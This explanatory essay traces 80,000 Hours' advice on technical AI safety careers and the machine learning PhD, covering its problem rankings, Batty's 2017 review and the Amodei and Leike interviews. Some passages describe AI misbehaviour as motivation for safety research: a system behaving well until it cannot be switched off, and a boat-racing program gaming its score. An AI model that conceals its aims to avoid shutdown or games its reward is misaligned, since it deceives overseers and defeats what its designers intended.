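# 80,000 Hours on technical AI safety careers and the machine learning PhD: the advice of 2015–2021 and how it changed

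## What is 80,000 Hours, and why did it advise people to work on AI safety?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want to do good through their careers. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill started it in Oxford in 2011. According to 80,000 Hours, the two were about to graduate and could find no career advice that tried to work out which jobs help other people most. They presented their first ideas in a lecture that February. Several people in the audience changed their plans because of it, and several asked them to set up an organisation. 80,000 Hours gained a full-time team in 2012. Its name refers to the number of hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years).

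80,000 Hours developed within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to find the most effective ways of helping others. Until April 2025 it was a project of Effective Ventures, the umbrella group that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. In its early years it strongly emphasised "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. According to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, the emphasis shifted from about 2015 onwards towards direct work, especially research, advocacy and policy.

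Donors pay for all of this. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* reports total gifts of about £45 million by January 2026. Over £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation began giving in 2017, and in May of that year it announced a grant of $1,125,000 for new staff, higher salaries and marketing (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The foundation's staff thought that 80,000 Hours had a good record of getting people to change their career plans, but that some of its documents were "salesy" and gave the organisation's work too much credit.

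80,000 Hours gave its advice through articles, a podcast, one-to-one coaching and a job board. Its problem profiles explain how pressing a world problem is and how to work on it. Its career reviews each assess one path, such as the machine learning PhD, which Richard Batty reviewed in June 2017. On the podcast, which began in 2017, Robert Wiblin, then the director of research, interviewed practitioners at length. Readers could move from one format to another. For example, the AI problem profile in 2017 linked to the career review of technical research and to a syllabus of technical reading, and its readers could then listen to a researcher describe the job.

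### How it ranked problems and careers

80,000 Hours wanted to know how much good one more person, or one more dollar, would do on a given problem. Nobody can measure that directly, so its staff split the quantity into three parts that they could at least estimate. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* credits the first version of the method to Coefficient Giving, later its largest donor. In words, the identity is:

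good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort per extra person)

The first term is *scale*, which is how much better the world would be without the problem. Cancer causes about 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, so cancer has the larger scale. The second is *solvability*, the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. Ageing scores low on solvability, however much harm it does, because many scientists think it is very hard to slow. The last is *neglectedness*, which is high when few people work on the problem or little money is spent on it. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on reducing factory farming. Because people tend to take the best opportunities first, the next dollar should do more good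 on factory farming, other things being equal.

Because the numbers differ so widely, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. This lets it add the scores instead of multiplying the raw quantities. When it rewrote the method in early 2017, 80,000 Hours began defining solvability in terms of a doubling of effort. Before that, solvability was a qualitative score.

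These three scores describe a problem without regard to who works on it. *Personal fit* measures how likely the reader is to excel at the work. It can add as many as four points, so someone who could lead the world in one field and has neither skill nor interest in another could sensibly choose the first even if it ranked a hundred times lower. 80,000 Hours justified this large bonus by saying that the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer.

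A choice between jobs also involves *career capital*, which 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* defines as the skills, connections, credentials and money that help a person have a bigger impact later. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Career capital* gives the example of graduate study in a quantitative subject, taken from 80,000 Hours' 2016 advice. Building career capital can therefore be a good reason to spend years on work that does little for anyone at the time.

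### Why AI came first

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from artificial intelligence as its most pressing problem since 2016. Robert Wiblin's problem profile, in its version from about 2017, gives the clearest account of its reasoning at the time. He argued that humans dominate other species because of their intelligence, and that if machines surpassed them, humanity's fate might depend on what the machines did. A machine pursues the goal its designers gave it, which may not be the goal they had in mind. Wiblin gave the example of a system told to reduce the incidence of cancer. It designs a drug that prevents cancer well enough for everyone to take it, but that kills them all years later, since dead people can't develop cancer. A more capable system would be harder to supervise, and it would have a reason to behave well until nobody could switch it off. Technical AI safety researchers look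 for methods that make such systems do what their designers and users intend.

Wiblin set out several objections. The economist Robin Hanson expected machines to overtake people so gradually, and in so many hands, that no single actor could do catastrophic damage. Others thought that well-behaved systems would be easy to build. Still others thought the work was premature, since future AI might use entirely different methods and make present research obsolete. Wiblin replied to this last objection that the solution might need a series of insights that could only come one after another, so starting early would save time later, and that even research that led nowhere would leave behind a community able to act. He told doubters in general that people buy insurance without being certain of a fire. That argument holds only if the safety work takes few resources and reduces the risk, so it depended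 heavily on the scores.

| Factor | Score | Judgement behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 of 16 | A 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 of 12 | About $10 million of funding a year |
| Solvability | 4 of 8 | Doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1% |

If the risk is 3%, the middle of the range, one per cent of it is 0.03 percentage points. Wiblin put the field at fewer than 100 people, so doubling it would take roughly 100 more, and each would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0003 percentage points, or one in 300,000. That is a tiny change in the odds, but a very large expected effect for one person's career if the catastrophe is bad enough. 80,000 Hours warned against putting weight on absolute figures of this kind and used the scores to compare problems.

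In the 2016 ranking, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI came out over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest of the ten areas scored. 80,000 Hours did not believe the real gaps were so wide, and with good reason. Of the three inputs for AI, only the funding could be counted. The size of the risk and the effect of more research were judgements, and if each was ten times too high, AI's total would lose four of the six points that a thousandfold lead is worth. The ranking also rested on a moral view. Under the rubric, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point scores the same as ending extreme poverty, which reflects how much weight the organisation puts on future generations. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today could accept all the ranking's facts and still order the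 areas differently.

Some people in the field were less pessimistic. Dario Amodei, who worked on safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory in San Francisco, gave the podcast a long interview in July 2017 (Wiblin 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). He thought it was perhaps more likely than not that the way to make advanced AI safe would become clear as researchers got closer to building it. He still considered safety work worth doing in case it didn't.

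80,000 Hours based its career advice on AI on both its ranking of problems and the claim that the field was talent constrained, meaning that a lack of able people held it back more than a lack of money did. Wiblin wrote that there was a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, and treated donating as a reasonable option for people whom the other roles did not suit. In its annual review for 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) listed technical AI safety research among its "priority paths" and still judged that a lack of skills slowed progress in its main problem areas more than a lack of funds did.

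### How small the field was

In April 2016, 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* estimated that total funding for research on the risks of superintelligent machines was well under $10 million a year. In February 2017, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a guest post on the site of AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies progress in AI, gave a more detailed count. Spending had risen from $1.75 million in 2014 to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and was loosely forecast to reach $10.5 million in 2017. These totals include work on strategy and outreach as well as technical research, but leave out mainstream computer science that might prove useful for safety. They also overstate the growth somewhat, because the post assumed that a researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year. Whenever someone left a charity for Google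 DeepMind, the total went up even if the amount of research did not.

At the end of 2016, the largest technical safety group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley with seven research fellows. AI Impacts estimated that DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just joined, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. The four groups together had about a dozen people, not counting academics on research grants. By the summer of 2017, OpenAI had about 55 staff, and Amodei told Wiblin that its safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person due within weeks.

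One hire could thus enlarge a leading team by half, and marginal differences of this kind count for a lot in the ranking method. But a team of two has few openings, and Amodei described OpenAI as very selective. The laboratories were short of researchers in the sense that they wanted a few more exceptional people, and they did not have jobs for everyone who trained.

### The PhD and the two laboratory jobs

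Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data or from trial and error, whereas older programs followed rules written by people. A PhD in machine learning is more like a research apprenticeship than a lecture course. The student joins the research group of a supervisor, usually a professor. American students spend much of the first year or two on advanced classes, while British students mostly start research at once. This is partly why the degree usually takes five to six years in the United States and about four in the United Kingdom. Many students receive a stipend, which is small compared with an engineer's salary.

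After that, the work goes in cycles. The student reads earlier research, picks a question, writes code to test an idea and runs experiments, many of which fail. If the results hold up, the student writes a paper and submits it to a conference such as NeurIPS or ICML, where other researchers decide whether to accept it. The thesis commonly consists of several papers on related questions, and the student defends it before examiners. Employers look at the papers and the supervisor's recommendation at least as closely as the degree, because together they show whether a person can find a good question and finish the research without much direction.

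A *research scientist* at an AI laboratory sets the research questions and leads the work on them. A *research engineer* builds the software for the experiments, gets the models to train, and carries out many of the experiments. OpenAI's Universe project shows how much the two jobs depend on each other. Universe was a platform on which AI agents could play thousands of browser games, and Amodei hoped to use it to study safety by training an agent on one racing game and watching how it went wrong on another. Scientists choose such a question and decide what counts as going wrong, while engineers make the platform fast and reliable. Universe had trouble with the engineering because the many copies of the learning program ran out of step with one another, which made the results hard to work with. By July 2017 OpenAI was moving to a different design.

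In practice the two jobs overlapped, and laboratories divided them differently. In 2017 and 2018, laboratories usually expected research scientists to have a PhD but often did not require one for research engineers. They were more flexible about the subject of the PhD. Amodei, a research scientist, had his in physics.

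## What did 80,000 Hours say about the machine learning PhD in 2015–2017?

In June 2015, 80,000 Hours reviewed the computer science PhD, mainly as a route into academia or high-level research in industry. It was not yet directing people who worried about AI into machine learning PhDs. *Should you do a computer science PhD?* (2015) advised readers to consider the degree especially if they expected to be among the top 30% of PhD candidates. The review itself, *Computer Science PhD*, lists drawbacks including five to seven years of low pay and the fact that fewer than 10% of graduates get tenure-track jobs, the university posts that can become permanent. Readers who wanted to work in industry would probably do better to go there directly. The review now also tells most qualified readers to think seriously about specialising in machine learning, but 80,000 Hours must have added that line later,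 because the line links to a review that did not exist until 2017.

### The guidance of 2015 and 2016

In December 2015, 80,000 Hours published a career review of AI safety research, which it then called "AI risk research". Its staff had spoken to leading academics, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and managers at AI companies. The summary, *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015), described several ways into the field. The work included forecasting and strategic research as well as technical research, so economists, philosophers and historians could contribute alongside computer scientists and mathematicians. A PhD was "a natural next step" but could "sometimes be skipped". The summary considered people interested in technical work a good fit if they had a place in a top-20 PhD or master's programme in computer science or mathematics, or thought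 they could realistically do well in one.

That is a test of ability, and a reader could pass it without enrolling. Wiblin used nearly the same test in the 2017 version of the AI problem profile, where he added that people did not need such a background to do the research. The 2015 summary also warned that working in the field carried some professional risk because other academics did not yet respect it much, although people who left could fall back on jobs in the technology industry. It also warned that the shortage of researchers relative to money was recent and might reverse.

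In April 2016, 80,000 Hours still described the main opportunity as research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics. The syllabus that followed in August was much more specific, and it put machine learning first. Its author was Jan Leike, a machine learning researcher who was working at DeepMind by 2017. Leike (2016), in *AI safety syllabus*, addressed undergraduates who were planning their degrees and people from other disciplines who wanted to move into the field. These were the main subjects, with one of the textbooks he recommended for each:

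| Subject | What it studies | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Algorithms that learn to predict from data | Bishop, *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* |
| Statistics | The mathematics underneath machine learning | Wasserman, *All of Statistics*, chapters 1–12 |
| Reinforcement learning | Algorithms that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward | Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*, chapters 1–6 and 8 |
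| Deep learning | Neural networks with many layers | Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, *Deep Learning*, chapters 1–12 |
| Classical AI | Logic, planning and the representation of knowledge | Russell and Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence*, chapters 1–17 |
| Game theory | Situations with several agents | Osborne, *An Introduction to Game Theory*, chapters 1–7, 14 and 15 |

Leike also included philosophy, because the discussion of AI safety began there. He considered formal logic, complexity theory and the mathematical verification of software more distantly related. He thought reinforcement learning was the most promising approach to general intelligence at the time, and warned that deep learning was moving so fast that its textbooks would soon be obsolete.

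Leike's ideal undergraduate studied both mathematics and computer science, chose harder classes over easier ones, and preferred theory to applied courses. For the thesis, he advised students to pick a supervisor who had time for them, even if that person was not famous, and to work on something the supervisor found interesting. He also advised them to try to finish a master's degree with at least one publication at an international conference, even if this delayed graduation.

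Leike called a PhD "generally an excellent idea" and said that employers usually required one before hiring somebody as a researcher. This was much firmer than the advice of eight months earlier. He reasoned that a PhD brings people to the cutting edge of research and teaches them to write papers and explain complicated ideas, all of which carries over to safety work. He recommended a PhD in machine learning, statistics or another subject close to AI, and said students should become competent in that subject before turning to safety, perhaps in the last year or two of the degree.

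The syllabus also covers Google's AI residency, a year of training in deep learning research open to people with any science or engineering degree. Leike's page rates it above a master's degree but describes it as harder to get into than a top graduate school, so few readers could have counted on getting in. Someone who already had an offer from a top PhD programme might do better to accept it.

### The 2017 review and its later edits

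On 19 June 2017, 80,000 Hours published a review devoted to the PhD. *Machine Learning PhDs* (Batty, 2017) recommended the degree to people with a quantitative background who wanted to have a positive impact. Batty was a generalist whose other career reviews listed by 80,000 Hours cover product managers in technology companies, government policy jobs and congressional staffers.

80,000 Hours has edited the review since then without marking the changes, but some additions can be dated by the interviews they link to. According to 80,000 Hours' archive, its podcast interview with Dario Amodei appeared in July 2017, a month after the review. The page also links to interviews with Paul Christiano (October 2018), two engineers who had left their PhDs (November 2018), and Chris Olah, who worked at leading AI laboratories without an undergraduate degree (August 2021). One addition changes the advice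 on how long a PhD takes by telling readers that they may be able to skip it and get a less senior industry job within a year. It cites the interview with the two engineers as evidence, so nobody who read the review in 2017 saw the passage in its present form.

Most of the rest is probably original. The salary figures date from June 2017, and several news articles in the footnotes were saved to a web archive only days before publication. But we can only detect an addition from its links if they point to something newer, and 80,000 Hours may have reworded other sentences too.

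The syllabus has also changed. It now recommends Batty's review, which came out ten months after the syllabus, and since April 2024 a notice at the top has directed readers to newer courses. The PhD review has no such notice, but *ML Safety Research Advice*, a later guide by GabeM for people entering the field, lists it as "outdated".

### Five reasons to do the PhD

80,000 Hours' *Machine Learning PhDs* opens with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Batty's first reason for doing the PhD was that machine learning was perhaps the most important technology of the next decade and relatively few people understood it. He measured demand by what large companies paid for small AI companies when they mainly wanted the staff. The median price was $2.5 million per employee (the source in his footnote has $2.4 million, from eleven deals).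 Twitter had paid $150 million for Magic Pony, a British company of 14 people. Batty thought the technology could prevent road deaths and make medical diagnosis cheaper, but could also lead to autonomous weapons, mass unemployment and, if highly intelligent software had the wrong goals, catastrophe.

The second reason was the chance to work on that last danger. Because 80,000 Hours scored AI highest in its ranking of problems, it expected work on AI to be the best option for people with machine learning PhDs, unless they already had significant experience in another high-priority area or disagreed about the importance of AI. They could do technical safety research, for which the PhD was "excellent preparation", or work on policy, where it gave them technical background and credibility. Batty did not say that safety researchers needed the degree, and he referred readers to the separate career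 review of technical research for that question.

The third reason, that machine learning is useful for many other problems, applied even to readers who rejected the ranking. Batty's main example was TREWScore, a system built at Johns Hopkins University that identifies patients at high risk of septic shock, hours before standard screening does. He also mentioned predicting dengue outbreaks, using satellite images to find villages that should receive cash transfers, and predicting which plant proteins would make the best meat substitutes.

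The fourth reason was money, in case the other plans failed. The figures below show total yearly compensation for machine learning engineers. Batty took them from Paysa, a salary website, in June 2017.

| Percentile | Total compensation |
|---|---|
| 90th | $240,000 |
| 75th | $192,000 |
| 50th | $150,000 |
| 25th | $117,000 |

Someone on such a salary could earn to give, but 80,000 Hours suggested this only as a temporary or backup option. It thought that people with machine learning skills would probably do more good by using those skills directly than by donating part of an industry salary. This was consistent with its view that AI safety needed researchers more than money.

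The salary table is weak evidence for doing a PhD, however, because its figures include jobs that require only a bachelor's or master's degree. Batty expected people with PhDs to earn towards the top of the range, but he had no separate figures for them, and elsewhere in the review he advised against a PhD for most of these jobs. High pay for engineers is a reason to learn machine learning, but not to spend four to six years on a doctorate first.

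His last reason was the work itself: students choose what to work on and when, understand their field deeply and have very able colleagues.

### The downsides, and when to do something else

Autonomy is also part of the first downside. Batty warned that PhDs are notorious for being psychologically hard, often because students feel isolated and struggle to adapt to working with so little direction. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should consider applying for grad school* (November 2017) adds that students get too little feedback on how they are doing, and that many worry about money and their prospects.

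The second downside was time. Students spend the whole degree on low pay, and those who drop out lose most of its value, which makes a PhD riskier than a job whose benefits come sooner. The third was competition. About 700 students had signed up for an introductory machine learning course at MIT, and the professor set preliminary homework to discourage some of them. If enrollment kept growing, or if the technology disappointed people and there were fewer jobs, a student who started in 2017 might graduate into a much worse market. Batty's first and fourth reasons depend on the skills staying scarce, so this downside weakens both.

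Batty wrote in the review that applicants for research positions in academia or industry would need a PhD, and that the degree could also help someone start a company that develops cutting-edge techniques. For most other industry jobs, including at firms such as Google, Batty thought that a master's degree was enough and that a PhD gave no advantage and was probably not worth the time. The review suggested data science, software engineering, quantitative trading or starting a technology company as options for people who did not want to be researchers or had little chance of succeeding in research.

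Chip Huyen's *Do I need a Ph.D. to work in machine learning?*, a guide for job applicants, supports the part about engineering, saying that roles that require a PhD are "the exceptions, not the norm". She is less strict than Batty about research. She says companies know that people can do machine learning research without a PhD, but many still ask for one because it signals that an applicant is serious, and because the staff who screen applications often cannot judge technical work. If she is right, Batty correctly described what employers asked for, but the requirement was weaker evidence than it seemed of what the work demands.

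He also compared the machine learning PhD with other doctorates. A statistics PhD overlapped with it a good deal, but the machine learning PhD was still better for anyone who wanted to work in machine learning. A computer science PhD in another area would usually be worse. An economics PhD might be better for people who cared more about AI policy or global poverty, who had studied economics, or who disliked programming. Students already doing a PhD in physics, statistics or applied mathematics could get machine learning experience without switching, by going to the machine learning group's meetings and then working with one of its researchers.

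### Getting in

Applicants needed strong quantitative skills, usually from a degree in a subject such as computer science, mathematics, engineering or physics. They had to know at least probability and statistics, multivariable calculus and linear algebra. European universities often wanted a master's degree too. American, Canadian and Australian ones often did not, but their programmes tended to last a year or two longer.

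Beyond that, admission depended almost entirely on applicants showing that they could do good research. Batty advised them to have one or two publications before they finished their degree, or at least a completed paper, even if no journal or conference had accepted it. He thought this important enough to justify graduating late. They also needed letters of recommendation, ideally from researchers the admissions committee would know, who could vouch for more than good marks. The personal statement should focus on research. Unless the planned work was purely theoretical, applicants also had to show that they could program.

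Grades mattered much less. The rough targets were a grade-point average of 3.6 at an American university, or a first or high upper second in Britain. Going above 3.6 helped little compared with more research experience. The targets for the GRE, the standard test for American graduate schools, were the 90th percentile overall and about 165 out of 170 on the quantitative section. Batty expected all these requirements to rise, since many departments had just received a record number of applications.

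This is a demanding list, and students need most of it before they start the PhD. An undergraduate who read the review in their first or second year could still find a summer research position and write a paper. Someone with a good job and no research experience would have needed a master's degree or something similar before applying.

Batty suggested that readers first test their fit, working from the quickest steps to the slowest. They could talk to a few PhD students, take an online course, enter online competitions and work through textbooks. Then they could try to replicate the results of published papers, which Amodei also recommended on the podcast, and after that do a summer research internship or a master's degree with research projects. The later steps are much better tests. Batty pointed out that research takes different skills from coursework, because a researcher concentrates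 on one narrow topic for years with little feedback, and an online course shows almost nothing about whether someone can bear that.

### Choosing a supervisor and a topic

Prospective students were advised to look for a research group that regularly published at the top machine learning conferences, and told that the group's reputation within the field mattered far more than the university's. But Batty warned against choosing on prestige alone, because the supervisor is a student's main mentor. He advised applicants to find a supervisor who shared their interests and to ask current students whether they were happy. Famous professors often had more money and better connections but were too busy to give feedback, so a rising junior professor could be the better choice. Some universities let students have one of each.

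80,000 Hours also advised applicants to check that funding would last for the whole degree and that their supervisor was not about to move, and to avoid a heavy teaching load. A supervisor's departure could be "catastrophic", since the student might find nobody else with the right expertise. People who wanted to work on AI safety would benefit from a university with a safety group, where they could start on the subject during the PhD and meet other researchers. Batty suggested that location could also help with jobs, and recommended British universities for connections with DeepMind and Stanford or Berkeley for Silicon Valley. He ranked internships at DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI research group in the top tier for reputation.

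He recommended deep learning and reinforcement learning. Deep learning had produced most of the field's recent successes, so both companies and safety researchers valued expertise in it. Reinforcement learning seemed a promising way to build software that, like humans, pursues long-term goals. It might also be easier to get into, since deep learning was attracting so much attention. A student could also combine the two. The application, such as vision or speech recognition, mattered less, provided that the student learned the underlying methods. Ideally it would be an area where progress had begun but not levelled off.

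### How good was the evidence?

80,000 Hours labelled the review a "shallow investigation". Batty had talked to several people who had done or were doing machine learning PhDs, including research scientists at DeepMind, the co-founder of a robotics company and students at top departments. He also drew heavily on an online guide to computer science PhDs by a professor at a leading department. 80,000 Hours labelled Wiblin's problem profile on AI "medium-depth", which meant at least five interviews with relevant experts and an in-depth investigation of at least one key uncertainty.

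People like these can explain how admissions work and what a good supervisor does, and the review is detailed and believable on both. But they are a poor guide to a beginner's chances, because research scientists at DeepMind are among the system's greatest successes and students at top departments have already got through its most selective stage. The review has no figures on how many people finish the degree, how many graduates get research jobs or how many go on to work on safety. Figures on safety work would have been hard to supply in 2017, when by Wiblin's estimate the whole field had fewer than 100 people. But the completion rate was available, and 80,000 Hours published it five months later.

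In the November post, 80,000 Hours reported that only 41% of Americans who started a PhD in computer and information science had finished within ten years. This was the lowest rate of any field it listed, compared with 52% in economics and 63% in the life sciences. American PhD students in general took 8.2 years on average and graduated at 33. In Britain, 57% of full-time students finished within five years. None of these figures is specific to machine learning, and strong students in good groups may well do better. But a completion rate below half still matters a great deal if, as Batty said, someone who drops out loses most of the PhD's value.

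The post also asked how much more productive a PhD would have to make someone. In its model, a year's work loses 8% of its value with each year of delay, because the problems are urgent. One person works from 25 to 70. Another spends eight years on a PhD and works from 33 to 70. If the PhD years themselves produce nothing useful, then to break even the second person must be more productive in every remaining year by the factor

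(1 − 0.92⁴⁵) ÷ (0.92⁸ − 0.92⁴⁵) ≈ 2

80,000 Hours put the answer at more than double, and thought such a gain quite possible but far from certain. The result depends heavily on the length of the degree. With the four to six years in Batty's review, the same formula gives a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7. The required gain would be smaller if the thesis work were itself useful, and larger if there were any chance of dropping out. The model also assumes that people with and without the PhD can do the same kind of work. If no laboratory would hire someone as a researcher without a PhD, the comparison is with a different job, and a factor of two may be easy to reach.

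Despite these numbers, the post encouraged people to apply. 80,000 Hours had recently coached several people it considered far too reluctant to do so, and it thought its readers sometimes underestimated their chances at top programmes. It named machine learning among the programmes it often recommended. It also worried that untrained people who went straight into difficult global problems could do harm, and thought a PhD gave some protection against this. The staff admitted that they had been more pessimistic about doctorates in the past, and feared that readers still thought they discouraged people from doing one. They added that people who got an offer should not necessarily accept it.

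## What did researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tell listeners about the PhD?

Robert Wiblin's podcast interview with Dario Amodei of OpenAI, who was hiring safety researchers, came out on 21 July 2017, a month after 80,000 Hours published its review of the machine learning PhD. His interview with Jan Leike, who had written the 2016 syllabus and by then worked on DeepMind's technical safety team, followed on 16 March 2018. Wiblin and Harris (2018) introduced the second interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, as partly a response to the first. Both guests recommended the PhD but also described alternatives, to which 80,000 Hours gave less space in its summaries of the episodes.

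### What kind of research the PhD was for

The advice depended on a view of what safety research is. Amodei thought researchers should take a problem they expected in far more capable systems, find a version of it in existing systems, and work on that, because they could then test their ideas by experiment. He told Wiblin about a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for passing targets along the course, and the program could score by circling through the targets in a small lagoon without finishing the race. It was maximising the score, but the score was a poor description of what its designers wanted.

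Amodei and Leike had both worked on a remedy, described in a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one, so nobody has to write down a scoring rule. A second program, the reward predictor, learns from many such choices to predict what the person would prefer, and the first program learns to behave in ways that the predictor scores highly. The person then compares new clips, and the cycle repeats. The researchers used about half an hour of these comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Leike said the method could fail if people stopped giving feedback while the program was still learning. The program's behaviour could then drift into situations that the predictor had never seen, and the predictor would go on giving confident scores that were wrong.

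Researchers who do this work have to train such programs, notice when they misbehave and work out why. Students practise the same things in a machine learning PhD, so the degree is an obvious preparation for this research. Amodei said his advice was about the safety work he was excited about, and that people who wanted to do the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's mathematical and logical work would need a different background. Leike suggested a PhD in logic for that.

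The two men differed somewhat on the value of theory. Leike had written a theoretical thesis in Australia and then spent about six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to do more theory. While there, he came to think that experimental work was neglected and easier to make progress on, though he still wanted other people to work on theory. Amodei was more suspicious of theory because he thought people who got no feedback from experiments could easily fool themselves. He wanted even mathematicians and philosophers working on safety to learn machine learning, so that they would at least understand the approach they were rejecting. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a blogger's notes on a talk with him that July, he thought safety work should be valuable as machine learning research even to someone with no interest in long-term safety.

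Amodei admitted that this could go wrong, because future systems might differ so much from present ones that the work had no bearing on their safety. He also thought powerful systems would almost certainly have some problems of their own. He was content with the bet because he would still have done useful machine learning. A reader who had picked the career to reduce catastrophic risk had less reason to be content with that outcome, so their case for the PhD depended on how strong the case was for studying future dangers in present systems.

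### Amodei's answer and Wiblin's summary of it

Amodei told Wiblin that a job at OpenAI or a similar organisation required an extremely strong background in machine learning and a deep interest in safety. He thought many people in AI already had the interest, and that the limiting factor was very strong machine learning talent. OpenAI did not lower its hiring standards for applicants who wanted to work on safety. He therefore advised getting a PhD in machine learning with the best people one could find, and said there was no limit to how much this helped. He saw no particular reason for a young student who wanted to do machine learning to take a doctorate in another field.

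He then qualified this by saying that some of his colleagues had backgrounds in neuroscience, mathematics or physics, as he did. Others had no PhD, and Chris Olah, his co-author on a paper about safety problems, had gone straight to Google without attending college. But Amodei warned that people without a PhD had to show even more technical ability than people with one.

A few minutes later, Wiblin concluded that the key advice was to "do a PhD in machine learning", and asked which universities to consider. Amodei first repeated that there were ways to avoid doing one. He said a number of people spent a year or two on a PhD, took an internship at OpenAI, DeepMind or somewhere similar, and got hired. Then he named Stanford, Berkeley, Cambridge, Oxford and Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, and said again that some of his colleagues had no doctorate. He thought the ability to keep up with the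 literature and make original discoveries mattered most.

Wiblin's written summary of the episode was also firmer than the conversation. It called a machine learning PhD the most natural way into AI and AI safety, although the word "natural" came from Wiblin's question. It mentioned that people can switch from physics or computer science, but left out that OpenAI hired people who had quit a PhD early or never started one.

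Still, Amodei supported Wiblin's emphasis on the PhD. He had told people to get the degree, and he said that OpenAI hired from PhD programmes because its staff knew many of the relevant professors. The degree therefore helped partly by providing contacts. A student in Bengio's group had a supervisor whose opinion OpenAI's staff valued, while an equally able person working alone had to get noticed some other way.

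Amodei was much less keen on the degree for people already some way into a career. Wiblin asked whether it was too late for someone in their mid-20s with a quantitative degree and no machine learning. Amodei answered that he had done none until he was 28 or 29. He advised against a second PhD for anyone who already had one. He said that Google wanted a doctorate for some positions but did not mind much about the subject, and that OpenAI did not care that much whether applicants had one. He recommended internships or the Google Brain Residency, the year of training that Leike's syllabus had also covered.

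### Leike's path and the shortage behind it

Much as in his syllabus, Leike recommended a degree in mathematics and computer science, then a first paper, then a PhD. Like Batty, he wanted applicants to have a paper because it shows that they can do research. He also recommended going to the main machine learning conferences to meet researchers, and studying their papers beforehand to have intelligent questions to ask.

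In its episode notes, 80,000 Hours turned these answers into a list of instructions, from the undergraduate degree to "get yourself hired". Leike's own advice was more flexible. He accepted other quantitative degrees, such as physics, and said that research engineers did not strictly need a PhD. He said that employers usually required one for researchers, but gave the Brain Residency and leaving a PhD midway as exceptions. The table shows what each man suggested to people at different stages.

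| Starting point | Amodei | Leike |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | A machine learning PhD with the best researchers available | Mathematics and computer science, a first paper, then a PhD |
| Degree in another subject | Reimplement models from papers, then an internship or the Brain Residency | Perhaps a master's degree in machine learning |
| PhD in another subject | The same steps, and no second PhD | Read up on machine learning, take an internship and publish a paper |

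Leike's main argument for the PhD was that DeepMind's safety team was most short of people with a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience. He said the team wanted to hire more of them but could not find enough who were also excited about safety. Wiblin and Harris used this as the headline quotation in an archived version of the episode page. Leike thought the field was so much shorter of people than of money that he would not worry about putting more money into it.

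Leike and Amodei described the shortage somewhat differently. Amodei thought there was enough interest in safety but too little first-rate skill in machine learning, while Leike was short of people who had both. If skill is missing, more people have to train, which takes years. But if many skilled researchers work on other things, a laboratory can also persuade some of them to change topic, which is much quicker. Leike said that anyone who could already do machine learning research should have all the skills that safety research required. He did not say how many candidates he lost for lack of skill and how many for lack of interest, so a listener could not tell how much one more PhD graduate would help.

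DeepMind did not care about the degree for its own sake. Leike described a PhD as a package of related skills that a researcher needs. Like Batty, he thought coursework selects for different skills. Researchers have to be comfortable with unanswered questions, see where a paper is weak and how to extend it, and judge their own work the same way. Leike thought people could learn a lot of machine learning from online courses and free papers, but not how to do research.

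This is a better argument for the PhD than the salary figures in the 2017 review because it explains what the years of study are for. It doesn't establish whether someone could acquire the package faster elsewhere, though Leike's phrase "or equivalent experience" implies that some people could.

Leike said that many senior researchers had left the universities, so fewer professors were training students just as more people wanted to study with them. High demand for machine learning researchers thus made the degree both more valuable and harder to get. Wiblin said that 80,000 Hours was often a little reluctant to recommend a PhD to people who were unsure they wanted to work in the area, because it took so long. Leike agreed that it was a big commitment, but pointed out that American students could leave with a master's degree after about two years, and that industry laboratories had hired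 some people halfway through.

### Skills first, safety later

Leike also thought that many people put too much weight on getting into safety research quickly and too little on building the skills for it. He told them to switch to it when they felt confident that they had those skills, which might be late in a PhD or after it. Some people avoided mainstream machine learning in the meantime for fear of helping to make AI more capable. Leike thought they worried about this too much and should concentrate on their career capital.

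He did not argue the point at length. In its favour, a single student adds very little to progress in a large field, and a badly trained safety researcher may add nothing to safety. But the plan postpones the useful work by several years, so it succeeds only if those years are available and people switch when the time comes. Both guests reassured listeners that demand was then high enough for people trained in machine learning to find a good job easily, and Amodei mentioned that a colleague had recently left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla. Offers like that make the PhD less risky for the student, but they can also draw away someone who started it to work on safety, and neither man said how often that happened.

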